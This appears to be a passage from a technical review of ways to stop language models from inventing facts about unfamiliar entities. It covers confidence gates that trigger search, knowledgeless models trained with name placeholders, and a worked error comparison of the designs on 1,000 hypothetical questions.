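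This is a proposal, not an experimental result, and the paper also explains why it is difficult. In a simulation, Yona and colleagues started with a model that gave wrong answers to 25% of questions and set a confidence threshold to reduce the error rate to 5%. The next table shows how many correct answers the model would have to withhold.

| AUROC for separating right from wrong answers | Correct answers withheld |
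|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | less than 5% |

Published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, according to the paper. Using a signal this weak in a gate involves the same trade-off as having the model act on it alone. A doubtful score does much less harm if it triggers a search instead of a refusal, because the user may still get the correct answer.

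When a model answers without search, Yona and colleagues suggest that it express doubt in words, so that it can still give answers that are correct but uncertain. They want "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Like semantic entropy, this standard would miss an invented answer that the model repeats every time. They call such errors honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can correct.

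Teaching a model to express doubt accurately is hard because the training examples are fixed while the model's knowledge changes. The model could also learn a shortcut, such as hedging about every rare name, instead of detecting whether it has facts about that person. To catch this, tests would have to include obscure people the model does know about. Yona and colleagues also want tests of search agents to penalise unnecessary searches and misplaced trust in a source, even when the final answer is right.

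Checking only once, before the answer, may not be enough because, as Qi and colleagues point out, an agent has to judge again after each search whether it can answer. *R³AG* (2026) describes trivia questions where a good search tool finds the answer but a weak one returns irrelevant documents. For these questions, the check would have to choose which search tool to use as well as whether to search.

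### Training a model without names

One way to make a model depend on outside evidence is to prevent it from learning facts about entities. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing the names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON74. A sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace might become "PERSON74 was born in", followed by a placeholder for the place. Each name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can still learn to follow who did what, but PERSON74 can be someone else in another document.

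The same process applies when the model is in use:

1. A program finds the names in the user's question and the supplied documents.
2. It replaces them with placeholders.
3. The model answers using the placeholders.
4. The program restores the original names.

Cohen and colleagues left dates and numbers in the text because they thought the model might need them to understand it. They trained pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on text with placeholders. They then fine-tuned both models on the training questions for each test.

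The following results are for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. LAMA tests knowledge of simple facts, Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain general knowledge questions, and FEVER tests whether a model can tell if a claim is true.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no documents | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| Natural Questions, with search results | 35.7 | 44.9 |
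| TriviaQA, with search results | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER, with search results | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The knowledgeless model could recall almost nothing but used documents better than the ordinary model did. Its scores were 26% higher on Natural Questions and 20% higher on TriviaQA, but only 6% higher on FEVER. It abstained on 19% of Natural Questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model. When the models could choose whether to search, the share of unsupported answers on Natural Questions was 13.2% for the knowledgeless model and 21.5% for the ordinary one.

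The knowledgeless model triggered a search for only 56% of the Natural Questions, yet it scored 44.9, the same as when it received search results for every question. This is puzzling because a model with almost no recall should do badly on questions for which it doesn't search.

This approach largely removes the need to detect unfamiliar names, because the model has hardly any familiar ones. With a placeholder instead of "Abe Lincoln", a model should be less likely to answer a question about the musician with the president's birthplace, though it could still rely on the wrong search result. But the system must search for facts about the president too. If the search fails or isn't allowed, the model has almost no other information to answer from.

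Cohen and colleagues checked 50 documents and estimated that the program that finds names missed about 13% of mentions. The program also gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, so the model has to infer from the text that both names refer to the same person.

Developers can't easily convert an existing model into a knowledgeless one. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on text with placeholders, its average closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, compared with 2.9% for a model trained that way from the start. However, the ordinary model's average score on tasks with documents rose from 43.1 to 46.8, about three-quarters of the way to the knowledgeless model's 48.1. A model may therefore get much of the benefit while keeping most of its memory, although the extra training could explain part of the gain.

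It is unclear whether any of this holds for leading models, which are far larger than the ones in these experiments. The largest training set had 20 billion tokens, compared with about 4 trillion for OLMo-2.

### A comparison on 1,000 questions

To see how the designs differ, suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, of which 50 are about entities the model has no facts about. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

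- **Memory.** The model can answer all 950 questions about known entities correctly. Any answer it gives from memory about the other 50 is made up.
- **Response to a flag.** Whenever a check flags a question, the system runs one search.
- **Model alone.** The model flags 70% of the unknown entities and 4% of the known ones. The first figure is close to Gemini 3.6 Flash's 69% abstention rate when Jung and Gonen asked it to describe invented entities. The second is a guess.
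- **Gate.** The probe flags 80% of the unknown entities and 10% of the known ones. This fits an AUROC of about 0.93, the score of Brzezinka's best probe at detecting invented names, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.
- **Search for an unknown entity.** The search finds the answer 60% of the time, which is a guess, and the model then answers correctly. If the search fails, the model gives an unsupported reply 44% of the time, the average failure rate after one search in the Minecraft test.
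- **Search for a known entity.** The results mislead the model into a wrong answer 2% of the time, which is also a guess.

In the table, a missed case is an unknown entity that the system doesn't search for, and a false alarm is a search for a known one. The first row shows a model that never searches and, like Bielik, never declines to answer.

| Design | Searches | Missed cases | False alarms | Wrong or unsupported replies |
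|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, never flags | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Model alone, flags 70% | 73 | 15 | 38 | 22 |
| Fixed search | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 28 |
| Gate | 135 | 10 | 95 | 19 |

The gate's 19 errors are 10 missed cases, about 7 failed searches that end in an unsupported reply, and about 2 known entities with misleading search results. Fixed search misses no unknown entities but spoils 19 good answers. If search results misled the model less than about 1% of the time, fixed search would make fewer errors than the gate, though it would still need more than seven times as many searches.

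The gate helps most when the model's familiarity signal doesn't affect its answers, cutting errors from 50 to 19. It makes only slightly fewer errors than a model that flags 70% of unknown entities, and that difference depends on the guessed rates. If that model flagged 39 of the 50 unknown entities instead of 35, it would make slightly fewer errors than the gate.

Using both checks could reduce errors further. If the system searched whenever either the gate or the model flagged a question, and their mistakes were independent, it would run 176 searches, miss 3 unknown entities, and give about 14 wrong or unsupported replies. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the probe and the model may misclassify some of the same invented names as familiar.

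If search is impossible and every flag leads to a refusal, the model alone would make up 15 answers and wrongly refuse 38 questions, while the gate would let through 10 made-up answers and wrongly refuse 95. The gate would need a stricter threshold for flagging questions unless a made-up answer did more than about 11 times as much harm as a false refusal.

The assumption about memory matters most. Suppose the model lacks the fact the user wants for 40 of the 950 known entities, and the checks flag these no more often than other known entities. The gate would then let 36 of the 40 through, raising its total to about 56 errors. Fixed search would make about 34 errors and become the most accurate design. A gate for ordinary use therefore needs to check the fact as well as the name, for example with a probe trained on individual facts.

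### Who can build each design

Anyone who can send questions to a model can add a fixed search step around it. *AB-RAG* (2026) describes a more selective version, which keeps retrieving until confidence in the answer seems high enough or the search budget runs out. It requires no training and works with closed commercial models, including those that don't provide token probabilities.

Improving the model's own judgement usually requires access to its training. Outsiders can fine-tune an open model to abstain, but with a closed model they mostly depend on instructions and any training options the company offers. A knowledgeless model is even harder to obtain, because someone has to train it from scratch.

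A gate that reads activations needs an open model or the developer's cooperation. Outsiders using a closed model can ask it whether it knows the entity, compare several of its answers, or look up the entity's page views, but these are only indirect substitutes for the internal signal.

Another substitute is to have an open model read the closed model's answer. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with their probes, the probes on larger models did better, but all of them did worse on text written by larger models. This may be because a small model can't recognise facts that only the larger one has learned. A small open model would therefore do worst when checking a leading commercial one, and running it would add to the cost of every answer.

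This substitute also works better on an answer than on a question. When an open model reads a question about an obscure mathematician, its activations show whether the open model recognises the name, but the closed model may have learned different names. The closed model's developer could avoid this problem by providing a familiarity score with each reply, as some companies already do with token probabilities.
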